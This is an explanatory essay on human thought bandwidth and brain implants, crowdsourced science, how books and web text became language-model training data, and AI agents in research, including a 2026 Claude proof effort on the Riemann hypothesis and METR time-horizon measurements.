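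His deeper objection was that faster input wouldn't produce faster thought. The retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and a large part of the brain specialises in extracting meaning from them. Extra data would help little unless engineers also upgraded the parts of the brain that interpret it, which make up most of the brain. But anyone who could build a replacement for most of a brain could build an AI, which wouldn't need to be implanted in a person.

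This is a strong argument against a data cable into the brain. It is weaker against modest additions, since an implant that improved only someone's memory would not have to replace everything else. It also applies more to input than to output, and Musk was complaining about output. Eyes take in millions of bits a second, while hands send out very few.

Zheng and Meister's estimate bears on his complaint. They count how many different outcomes a person can reliably choose among in a given time, and ignore variations that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist hits the keys. A typist who manages 120 words a minute produces about 10 bits a second. Professional players of the video game StarCraft move their fingers very fast but also produce about 10 bits a second, because they have fewer keys to choose from.

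Their best evidence that the hands aren't to blame comes from people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a player who memorises one takes in 65 bits. Tommy Cherry did it in about 5.5 seconds and then solved the cube in about 7.5 seconds. That gives

$$\frac{65\ \text{bits}}{5.5\ \text{seconds}} \approx 11.8\ \text{bits per second}$$

for a phase in which his hands had very little to do. If slow hands were the main limit, he should have spent far longer turning the cube than looking at it.

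Zheng and Meister say that people feel they have much more to express because they could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, though they can only do one. They call this "the Musk illusion", and predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, a rate a telephone could handle. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a natural speed limit, which neural engineering may not be able to overcome.

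The figure of 10 bits a second is rough. Estimates in Zheng and Meister's table range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects. The table gives 39 for speech, based on syllables, and 13 for listening to English, based on how predictable the text is. But a fivefold error would hardly help Musk's case, which requires people to think many thousands of times faster than they can express themselves.

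Some critics say the estimate leaves out much of what the brain does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist quoted by The New York Times, pointed to the unconscious signals that keep people upright and help them recover from a trip, which would add vastly more bits. He still found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, makes a related point with arithmetic. Suppose each of 14 groups of joints can take 10 positions and changes 10 times a second. Describing the body's posture then takes

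$$14 \times \log_2 10 \times 10 \approx 465\ \text{bits per second}$$

Matt Angle runs Paradromics, so he has an interest in fast implants, but he accepts that people make decisions slowly. He defends high-capacity devices because an implant may need to record a great deal of brain activity to find the few bits that matter, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. He also thinks people want to feel that they are moving a limb themselves, rather than just tell a robot to pour the beer. Both are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but neither suggests that anyone will think faster.

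A better objection is that Zheng and Meister measured only tasks with a visible result. Someone might have a much faster stream of plans and ideas that never reaches the hands. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that nobody has measured such a stream, but gives reasons to doubt that it is thousands of times faster. Brains evolved to control bodies, and the main brain rhythms run at similar speeds in mammals whose brain sizes differ by a factor of thousands. A skilled cube solver picks only a few moves a second, while trained habits, touch and the cube's own mechanism handle the details. An implant could carry out each choice sooner without speeding up the next one.

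### Which thoughts count as messages

Jiang also distinguishes between what an implant can record, what a decoder can make out, and what the person means to say. More electrodes directly increase only the first. A decoder may detect a word that the user was reading silently, considering or holding back, so the user still has to choose and confirm the message. In 2025, Stanford researchers who decoded imagined speech tried one solution, a password that users had to think before the system would start decoding. This prevents unwanted decoding between messages, but it doesn't indicate which of two half-formed sentences the user prefers.

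Text prediction can make an implant look faster than the person using it. If someone thinks "decline politely" and a language model writes a 200-word letter in a second or two, the user has contributed only a short instruction. The letter may be exactly what they wanted, but they have to read it to find out, and an implant doesn't make reading much faster.

Amdahl's law also applies when someone consults an AI about a hard question. Suppose they take one minute to type the question, two to read the answer and three to think about it. An implant that sent the question instantly would make the exchange only 1.2 times as fast. If it also let them understand the answer instantly, which no implant can do, the exchange would still be only twice as fast.

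However, a scientist who picks the right one of a thousand possible experiments supplies only about 10 bits, and those bits might save years of work. So the human part of a team may still be useful despite a low rate of communication. This suggests that the person's value lies in choosing well, which a faster connection does little to improve.

### Writing into the brain

Vinge's larger figure was for input, where the brain's existing channels also have spare capacity. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve can carry up to about 100 million bits a second, a hundred times what Vinge thought a link into it might carry. People take in only a tiny part of that for later use. At 10 bits a second, Norman, the chimpanzee in Vinge's story, would have needed about three million years to learn the files he copied in six weeks.

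Early attempts to restore sight with electrodes in the eye went badly. Zheng and Meister report that all the patients remained legally blind, and that the main companies closed and left them with unsupported hardware. They suggest that a camera and a computer could describe the scene aloud instead. Angle replies that people who have lost their sight want to see their children's faces again, and that a description is a poor substitute. A newer retinal chip, PRIMA, has done better. In a trial reported in 2025, it meaningfully improved the eyesight of 26 of the 32 patients who completed a year. Like the speech implants, it replaces a damaged part of a channel that the brain can already use.

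Skills would be much harder to write into a brain. Jiang gives the example of copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another. Over years of practice, the first pianist's brain has adjusted to that pianist's own hands, muscles, hearing and way of correcting mistakes, and the copied pattern would have to fit the second pianist's instead. Stimulation might help someone learn faster, but they would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could supply purely factual knowledge. According to *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of his book, Bostrom thought even that was unlikely, because each brain represents concepts in its own way.

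Vinge's embryo experiments were meant to get around this difficulty by letting the brain and the device develop together. But someone would have had to succeed with human embryos by about 2010 for the first people who developed this way to be adults in 2030, the last date in Vinge's range.

### Neuralink and Merge Labs

On 28 January 2026, Neuralink had 21 participants in trials across the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, updated at the end of October, still gives that count and notes that no health regulator has approved any of the company's devices. Neuralink says it has recorded no serious side effects from the implant. Musk announced plans on 31 December 2025 for high-volume production and almost fully automated surgery in 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*. The company also plans to start implanting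 healthy people by 2030, according to UNIAN. Cheaper, safer surgery would weaken Bostrom's first objection but not his second.

Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which launched in January 2026 with $252 million from investors including OpenAI. It wants to connect with neurons using molecules and carry the signals by ultrasound, without putting implants into brain tissue. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) quotes the company as thinking "in decades rather than years". If it succeeds, far more healthy people might be willing to try a direct link than would agree to surgery. But in chess, teams of humans and computers stayed ahead of computers alone for less than twenty years, and a link that takes decades to build may arrive when people can add little to what AI can do alone.

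Altman's idea of merging doesn't depend on this hardware. He wrote in 2017 that the merge had already started, and pointed to phones, social media and search engines.

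## How the networked written record became training data, 2001–2026

Phones and search engines connect people to each other as well as to machines. Since 1993 Vinge had hoped that people and the internet together might become a greater mind, and in the 2000s he wrote fiction about everyday life as that began to happen.

### Schoolchildren and hobbyists

In Vinge's novella "Fast Times at Fairmont High" (2001), schoolchildren wear computers in their clothes and contact lenses that draw graphics over whatever they look at. Adults can't keep up with these children, who are themselves afraid of the fifth graders. Finney (2002), in *Vinge's Fast Times*, found the technology completely believable but not the pupils. They easily solve problems like those in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics exam for university students, and can learn in a couple of hours a programming language that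 took one pupil's father three years to learn. Finney didn't see how better displays and connections could make this possible, but Yudkowsky replied that it sounded reasonable to him. In a later message, Finney challenged readers to find even one question on the 2000 Putnam that many pupils of that age could answer with the internet and mathematical software.

A child with the right program could now answer nearly all of them. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. But Finney's doubt was about the children, and the program does the mathematics without making its user any better at it. He noticed that many pupils in the story cheat, and he thought the school tolerated this because getting help from the network is a useful skill. The school also sets one exam that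 pupils must take without the network, which better tests what they have learned.

Vinge returned to this world in his novel *Rainbows End* (2006), which he dedicated to "Internet-based cognitive tools" such as Wikipedia, Google and eBay. At the start, schoolchildren in Algiers and public-health hobbyists elsewhere detect an epidemic before the responsible European agency does. Two months later, sales of honeyed nougat jump just after an advertisement at a football match. Millions of people debate the cause and decide the timing was a coincidence. Their reasoning is sound, because anyone who watches a trillion things should expect about a million one-in-a-million events.

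But they are wrong. A European intelligence officer has the disease agency investigate, and its analysts produce a thousand conjectures and half a million possible tests. They show the stadium's advertisements to different groups of people and find that one of them makes people want nougat only if they have had a particular virus, which means that someone is testing a weapon. The crowd noticed the pattern but couldn't run the experiments needed to find its cause. MIT Technology Review's *Vinge's Singular Vision* points out that the novel's swarms of analysts can also collapse into arguments about procedure.

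Vinge was more enthusiastic in a 2012 interview with the education writer John Moravec, whose *The Singularity and schools* quotes him calling the successes of crowdsourcing "astounding". Vinge said nobody had yet built a computer with human-level intelligence, but the world already had an "installed base" of seven billion human minds. He thought networks could make better use of them, especially by bringing together people with very different skills. That year he also predicted that from 2013 to 2019, groups with good computer support would make the public the most powerful intellectual force.

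### What online groups achieved

Foldit, a game that researchers at the University of Washington released in 2008, is one of the best examples of what he meant. Players fold a model of a protein, and the program awards more points for lower-energy shapes, since real proteins tend to settle into them. In 2011 the researchers reported that players had worked out the structure of an enzyme from a monkey virus within three weeks, after scientists had failed for more than a decade. Members of one team took turns improving the model. Few players had any training in biochemistry, but they could see when a shape looked wrong, and the computer did the physics calculations.

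In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, invited readers of his blog to look for a new proof of a theorem about noughts and crosses in many dimensions. The theorem says that marking any fixed share of the cells, however small, must complete a line if the board has enough dimensions. After 37 days, 27 people had written about 800 comments for the project, called Polymath, and Gowers announced that they had probably succeeded.

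A later Polymath project shows more clearly what such a group adds, because the new ideas came from two mathematicians, each working alone, and the group greatly improved their results. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by no more than 70 million, and Polymath reduced this limit to 4,680. James Maynard then found a different method that brought it down to 600, and the group used his method to reach 246.

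This fits Bostrom's assessment in *Superintelligence*. He thought better networks and organisations were already increasing what humanity could do and might eventually produce a weak form of collective superintelligence, but he expected them mainly to speed up other routes to superintelligence. A large group does well when it can divide a problem into parts, as Polymath could when it improved Zhang's estimates, but adding people doesn't necessarily help with a problem that needs one very good idea. Vinge's prediction for 2013 to 2019 also looks too optimistic. Wikipedia kept growing, but no online public became that good at solving problems in general.

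Software soon took over Foldit's best-known task, predicting protein structures. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many structures about as accurately as laboratory experiments could determine them. DeepMind had trained it on about 170,000 structures that scientists had deposited in a public database over decades for one another to use. These presumably included the monkey-virus enzyme. By keeping good records, the players and scientists had helped to build a better predictor than themselves.

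### From the library to the training set

Vinge had imagined a much rougher way to digitize books in *Rainbows End*, where a company feeds a university library into a tree shredder and blows the scraps through a tunnel lined with thousands of cameras. Software matches the torn edges to put the text back in order, much as geneticists reconstruct a genome from fragments. One character predicts only a few wrong words per million volumes. A retired dean objects that he rarely found what he was looking for on the shelves, but often found a nearby book that answered a question he hadn't thought to ask.

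In the novel, the company wants people to search the text. By 2011, Vinge was also thinking about machine readers. He told the librarians that no human would ever see most stored data, and that any "miracles" in it were for machines to find. He thought people could turn nearly everything written more than 70 years earlier into a beautifully organised collection if doubts about copyright didn't stop them. He said the two main problems with large stores of data were that they needed structure and that nothing limited what they might include. Language models later learned from huge amounts of largely unstructured text.

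The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. In 2024 it hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project to obtain "all the books in the world". His team bought millions of printed books, many of them used. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

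According to the order, Anthropic especially valued books for their accurate facts, clear organisation and good prose. The judge thought the company could have trained its models without any books, but would have had to spend more on writers, engineers and electricity. He ruled that training on the books was fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build its library from pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims.

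Dagens' *Fury as AI's hunger for data destroys rare books* explains that by 2026 books from before the boom in generative AI were also attractive as training data because they contain mostly human writing, whereas newer text may come from a model. Booksellers reported unusually large orders that summer, and stories spread online that companies were destroying the last copies of eighteenth-century works. SmarterArticles' *Cut Apart for AI Training* (2026) finds almost no evidence for those stories. One Dutch rare book dealer received a request for 3,001 titles, but most were academic books from 2020 and 2021.

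Models read text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. English averages roughly four bytes a token, so the 20 terabytes that Vinge gave for the Library of Congress in 1950 would be

$$\frac{20 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{4\ \text{bytes per token}} = 5 \times 10^{12}\ \text{tokens}$$

or 5 trillion. Vinge put a question mark after his figure, and it was probably too high. A book of 100,000 words takes up about 600 kilobytes, so 20 terabytes would hold 33 million of them, and the library had roughly nine million books and pamphlets in 1950. The table uses his figure anyway.

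| Text | Tokens | Compared with Vinge's library |
|---|---|---|
| Classical Greek literature (Vinge's figure) | 60 million | 1/80,000 |
| GPT-2 training text, 2019 | 10 billion | 1/500 |
| GPT-3 training, 2020 | 300 billion | 1/17 |
| Library of Congress in 1950 (Vinge's figure) | 5 trillion | 1 |
| Llama 3 training, 2024 | 15 trillion | 3 times |
| Qwen3 training, 2025 | 36 trillion | 7 times |

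OpenAI built GPT-2 and GPT-3, Meta built Llama 3, and the Chinese company Alibaba built Qwen3. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write passable essays. Vinge was therefore right that much of what people had hoped for from AI needed no more text than the library held, even if the library was only a quarter as large as he guessed. Later developers found that more text made their models better, and they used much more than the library held.

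Most of that text came from the web. At about 1.3 tokens a word, seven million books of 100,000 words each would come to 0.9 trillion tokens, or 6% of what Llama 3 used. Basir (2026), in *AI giants reportedly outsourcing to middlemen to secretly buy and destroy millions*, puts all the books ever published at 30 to 40 trillion tokens, but gives no source. For his 130 million titles to reach that total, they would have to average about 180,000 to 240,000 words each. At 100,000 words each, they would total about 17 trillion tokens, less than half of Qwen3's training set.

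Modern training sets include text written by models as well as by people. Alibaba used earlier models to extract text from scanned documents and to write textbooks, questions and computer code to train Qwen3. A model trained on such material still learns indirectly from people, because the earlier models learned from human writing, but it can also inherit mistakes the earlier models introduced.

### Predicting the next token

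The court's order describes how a book becomes training material. Engineers copy it from the library, remove page numbers and repeated headers, and convert the text into tokens, each with a number. The model is then given a passage and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares these probabilities with what the writer wrote.

The usual measure of error is the average negative log probability. For a text of *N* tokens,

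$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, given all the earlier ones. Suppose it gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their errors are 1, 2 and 3 bits, and the average is 2 bits. A perfect prediction would have an error of zero. The estimate that English carries about one bit per character uses the same measure, with human readers doing the guessing.

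A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers in its network, of which GPT-3 has 175 billion. After each batch of text, a program calculates whether increasing each weight slightly would raise or lower the error, and by how much. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here *η* sets the size of the step. Tokens to which the model gave a low probability have the largest effect. If it gave the right token a probability of 25%, the push to raise that token's score is 75 times as strong as if it had given it 99%. Repeating this update over trillions of tokens turns a network with random weights into one that predicts text well.

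Predicting text can require knowledge because writers used knowledge to choose their words. To predict the number in "a ship that covers 1,700 yards in three minutes is travelling at 17 knots", a model must reproduce a memorized sentence, apply the navigators' rule or do the division. Training rewards all three equally on that sentence, but only the last two help with a ship that covers 1,900 yards.

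Models do memorise some passages. The court accepted, for the sake of argument, the authors' claim that Anthropic's models had memorised their books almost word for word. But a model is too small to store all its training text this way. The smallest Llama 3 has 8 billion weights, which take up about 16 gigabytes. Its 15 trillion training tokens would take up about 60 terabytes, or 3,750 times as much. Even very good compression falls far short of that ratio, so most of what the model keeps must be patterns that occur in many texts.

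The steps people write down while solving a problem can matter more than their answers. Worked steps allowed Bai and colleagues' small network to learn multiplication. People wrote such steps in textbooks, proofs and forum posts to help themselves or one another. The Polymath comments, which include false starts, show much more of how mathematicians found a proof than the published paper does.

### Why text alone was not enough

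In 2007 researchers at Google trained language models for translation on as many as two trillion tokens, almost seven times what GPT-3 would use. Their models counted how often each word followed the four words before it. This improved Google's translations, but the models couldn't write an essay or follow an argument because they used only the previous four words. When Vinge published *Rainbows End*, researchers had the text but lacked a method for learning these skills from it.

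Much of the difference came from the transformer, which other Google researchers introduced in 2017. It lets a model use any earlier token in the passage when predicting the next one. It also lets the model process all the tokens in a passage at once during training, which suits the chips used for AI.

Computing power was another large part. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. For GPT-3 this comes to

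$$6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.2 \times 10^{23}\ \text{operations}$$

The fastest supercomputer of 2007 performed about 4.8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so it would have needed about 21 years. Vinge always said his dates depended on better hardware, and he was right about that.

Developers have since added reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which needs no human text to copy. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each result, and training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported using this method on a model that had so far mainly learned to predict text, without giving it written-out reasoning to imitate. The model's single-attempt accuracy on an American high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

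This is close to Ashby's amplifier, but random symbols would almost never contain a correct proof, so it helps enormously to start with a model trained on many proofs. In 2025 Yue and colleagues found that, given enough attempts, models without reinforcement learning solved at least as many problems as models with it. On that evidence, reinforcement learning mostly made the models quicker to find solutions they could already reach.

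But Yue and colleagues tested models after fairly short training, and games show that a machine can go well beyond human examples through practice. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and beat Stockfish. It could learn from each result because the rules of chess determine who has won. Where a program can check the result, human writing is a useful starting point but needn't limit what a machine can learn.

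### Recording people at work

Most books and articles leave out what the author deleted, looked up or tried first. Bush wanted researchers to save some of this as trails between documents, and AI developers now collect far more detailed records to train their models.

Programmers have kept one such record for decades. Version-control software stores each change to a program, usually with a short note explaining its purpose to colleagues who might need to understand or undo the change. A model can learn from these changes and notes how to get from a request to an edit. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues released CommitPack, which contains four terabytes of these changes in 350 programming languages.

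Prompts, the requests that people type into a model, are also useful. A small number of them, along with good responses and rankings, can make a large model's knowledge much easier to use. To train InstructGPT, described in 2022, OpenAI took prompts from customers, added some of its own, and paid people to write good responses and rank the model's attempts. The first stage of training used only about 13,000 prompts. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large.

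Users can supply this feedback unintentionally, just by doing their work. Cursor, a code editor, suggests changes as a programmer types, and the company that makes it can learn which suggestions are useful from whether the programmer accepts or ignores them. In September 2025 the company reported that training on these choices had produced a model that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

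Screen recordings can teach a model actions that nobody puts into words. In 2022 OpenAI paid people to play the video game Minecraft while software recorded the screen, keyboard and mouse for about 2,000 hours. A model trained on these recordings learned to infer from the video which keys a player had pressed, and researchers used it to label 70,000 hours of ordinary online video. A second model learned to play the game from those labeled videos, and after reinforcement learning it could make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes.

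In these cases, storing thought and supplying training data have become almost the same activity. Writers whose books are in the Library of Congress could not have known that machines would learn from them, but the Minecraft players were working for that purpose. Someone who uses an AI tool at work may be in between, getting real help while leaving a record that a company can use to train a system to do more of the same job.

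### Libraries, markets and minds

Farrell and colleagues argue that large models, which are made from human records, are best understood as a new way for people to use information that others have accumulated. Their comparisons include representative democracy, which condenses the opinions of millions of voters into a few decisions, much as a market condenses what buyers and sellers know into a price.

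Shalizi (2025), one of Farrell's co-authors, notes that culture passes from one mind to another only through speech, writing, diagrams or demonstrations. A cultural technology such as printing changes how this happens, and he thinks language models do too. He calls them "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

This explains why a model can discuss almost any subject people have written about, and why training on better writing gives better results. Experiments by Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik also offered some support for this explanation. The researchers asked children, adults and language models how to draw a circle without the usual tool, giving them choices that included a ruler and a round-bottomed teapot. The ruler is more closely associated with drawing, but the teapot has the right shape. Children and adults chose the teapot more often than the language models of the time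 did. However, the best model did much better than the older ones, so the result is weak evidence about models in 2026.

Others think prediction on this scale produces understanding. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that a model can't predict the next word really well without understanding the text. The ship example makes this plausible, because a program that can handle any distance has learned something more general than a list of sentences. "Retrieval" is also a strange word for what the model does, since it may give an answer nobody has ever written down. Shalizi could reply that markets also produce prices nobody has written down, and few people think a market has a mind.

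Whether a model resembles a library depends more on how it was trained than on where its knowledge came from. People also learn most of what they know from others, and we don't think of them as libraries. A model trained only to predict text can continue an argument for either side, so the comparison to a library seems natural. Reinforcement learning trains a model to get results, and AI agents now pursue a task for hours, choosing their own steps. *AI as Social Technology* calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. That is a reasonable warning about motives, since a machine can pursue a goal someone gave it without wanting anything, but a machine that does so reliably can still cause many of the same problems as one with its own goals.

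Viewing large models as cultural technologies can leave room for thinking about the Singularity, although Farrell wrote in August 2025 that this perspective pushes such thinking to one side, in a post quoted in New Savanna's *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025). On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson describes groups of people as "super-intelligences" that already exist, because they can do many things no individual can. Markets and bureaucracies organise such groups. If large models belong with markets and bureaucracies, they may be part of the route that Vinge called humanity plus computer networks. He thought that route could lead to superhuman intelligence without any machine that was a mind by itself.

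## AI systems that use tools and do research, 2022–2026

Language models learned from information that people had recorded outside their heads, and they now record information externally too. A model's weights usually stay fixed while it works, and it can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a long task soon involves more information than it can hold. Developers have the model write things down and read them back, much as schools teach students to do long multiplication on paper.

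### Scratch paper, calculators and files

The simplest method uses only text. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave a large model a few school word problems with the working written out. The model then wrote out its own working on new problems, and its score rose from 18% to 57%. As it works, the model uses the steps it has already written to predict the next one.

Later that year *ReAct* (Yao and colleagues, 2022) alternated written reasoning with actions. The model wrote what it needed to find out, searched Wikipedia, read the result and wrote its next step. *Toolformer* (Schick and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to decide when to use a calculator, a search engine or a calendar. A program inserted possible tool calls into ordinary text and kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict. On one set of simple arithmetic problems, the resulting model got 40%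 right, while GPT-3, about 26 times as large, got 14%. These methods are now of historical interest, since developers routinely train models to use tools.

How much tools help a model depends on what it lacks. In November 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot reported that its Kimi K2 Thinking model scored 24% without tools and 45% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by specialists. On an American mathematics competition, running code raised its score only from about 95% to 99%.

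In a test that Anthropic described in September 2025, deleting old search results from a model's view improved its performance on long searches by 29%. Letting it also keep notes in files raised the improvement to 39%, so the notes improved performance by only about 8% over deletion alone. Norman, the chimpanzee in Vinge's story, also did better once irrelevant files stopped flooding his mind.

A model can also hand parts of a task to copies of itself or to other models. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that one model directing several others did 90% better on an internal research test than a model working alone. But on a public test of web searching, the amount of text the models processed accounted for about 80% of the differences in performance. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from processing more text rather than from dividing the work well.

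### One agent's attempt on the Riemann hypothesis

An attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in the summer of 2026 shows an agent using all of these methods. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are spread out. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard estimate gives 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate for primes up to *x* is never wrong by more than

$$\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

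for any *x* above 2,657. For a million, that is about 550. The size of the error depends on the zeros of the zeta function, the points where this function equals zero. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros that matter lie on one vertical line. By the summer of 2026, mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them.

Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic and is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of the company's Claude model to attempt the whole hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes what followed. The resulting paper, which lists Claude as its author, includes a history based on the transcript. In the first session, the model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner urged it to have more faith in its abilities, it replied that confidence could not replace a proof and that it would report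 only what survived review.

The model then started 23 copies of itself, called subagents, each with a different approach. Each had to write out its reasoning, name the first step it couldn't justify, and test its method on functions that resemble the zeta function but have zeros off the line. A method that "proves" the hypothesis for one of these functions must contain a mistake. Over a day and a half, the model used about 60 subagents, which ran 2,400 commands and wrote hundreds of short programs. The two sessions together produced 31 million tokens, about as much text as 240 books of 100,000 words.

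The useful result came from a subagent whose assigned method had failed. It had been trying to limit one quantity and noticed that counting the opposite quantity said something about zeros on the line. In this count, each zero on the line contributes at most one. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, and each pair contributes at most one. Known facts about primes show that the total is at least about three quarters of the number of zeros, *N*. So if *s* zeros are on the line,

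$$s + \frac{N-s}{2} \ge \frac{3N}{4}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad s \ge \frac{N}{2}$$

The coordinating model wrote that this was probably wrong, because mathematicians had taken 80 years to reach the existing record. It sent the argument to three more copies of itself, and each checked for a different kind of mistake without access to the others' work. Another copy searched the literature, and another re-proved a key step given only its statement. Sumner then asked whether the figure could go higher, and a new copy found an inequality that raised it to two thirds. The final figure was 67.2%.

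After ten independent checks, the model wrote that more checks of its own would add nothing and that the argument needed a human specialist. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, confirmed the argument, and two outside experts examined the paper.

The main ingredients were already in print, in a recent series of papers and an article from 2000, but the subagents found no sign that anyone had combined them. Dunbar, the mathematician in "Bookworm, Run!", wanted a person joined to a computer to make this sort of connection. Here the computer made it, while Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going". The paper's acknowledgments call him a co-author in every meaningful sense, which is generous. He started the work, kept it going and asked a good question, but Engelbart probably wouldn't have called this augmentation, because he counted a person's understanding as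 part of it.

### Whether people with these tools build AI faster

Engelbart wanted to augment programmers first so that they could build better tools, and AI companies now have a chance to do the same. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon": the length of the tasks it completes on half of its attempts, based on how long they take a skilled human. METR (2026) reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

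The time horizon has recently doubled about every 3.6 months. Margondai and colleagues put the earlier doubling time at about seven months. The horizon grows about tenfold in a year at the recent pace, compared with 3.3-fold at the earlier one. This is consistent with AI tools speeding up AI development, but companies were also spending far more on chips and staff, so the faster growth can't be attributed to the tools alone.

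Success half the time is also a low standard for unsupervised work. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that METR's earlier data fit a model in which failure is equally likely at every point in a task. If a model's time horizon is *H*, its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is then

$$p = 2^{-t/H}$$

With a horizon of 27 hours, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 8.7 hours, but 99% only on tasks of about 23 minutes. However, if a checker can reject every failure, ten independent attempts at a 27-hour task have a 99.9% chance of producing at least one success.

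Some of METR's tasks resemble the work of building AI. Margondai and colleagues cite an earlier comparison on such tasks. Agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but only half as high when both had 32 hours. By November 2026, METR had found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

Anthropic's figures suggest that it already relies heavily on its own model, Claude. According to an October 2026 securities filing reported by Infobae, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1%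 in February. That estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

The two measures suggest very different gains. If the work that Claude led had taken no human time, and everything else had gone on as before, the same staff could have done

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.26} \approx 1.35$$

times as much. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time. But nothing in this estimate suggests that research is going 45 times faster, and engineers may now produce a great deal of code that nobody would have thought worth writing by hand.

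People also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster. Afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both results were compatible with no effect. METR suspected that the real gains were larger, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had left out some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and AI probably helped most with those tasks. METR decided to change the experiment because so many people no longer wanted to work without AI.

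More coding does not produce as much more software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. These figures are what Amdahl's law would give if coding went 2.8 times as fast and made up only 36% of the work behind a release:

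$$\frac{1}{0.64 + \dfrac{0.36}{2.8}} \approx 1.3$$

The rest might include deciding what to build, testing it and agreeing that it is ready. The calculation is only an illustration, but it shows that a very large gain in one part of a job can produce only a modest gain overall.

For *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, though METR's first trial is a reason to treat that number with caution. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

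AI research has this bottleneck too. A model can suggest a hundred changes to a training method in an afternoon, but testing one of them at full scale may occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Augmented researchers probably build AI faster, but by much less than the growth in code suggests. The intelligence explosion Good described would require AI to speed up the experiments as well, or to choose them so well that researchers needed far fewer.

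### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is an unusually favourable test of what people and AI can do together, because it doesn't require a laboratory and a computer can check proofs written in a suitable language, such as Lean.

A year before the Riemann proof, the most publicised claims were about search. In October 2025 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to several unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Marcus points out in *Erdosgate* that the model had found existing papers that solved them. In December the mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem by itself. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*, Schmitt's paper labelled every paragraph as human or AI and linked to the prompts. Few later announcements have shown as clearly which work was human and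 which was AI.

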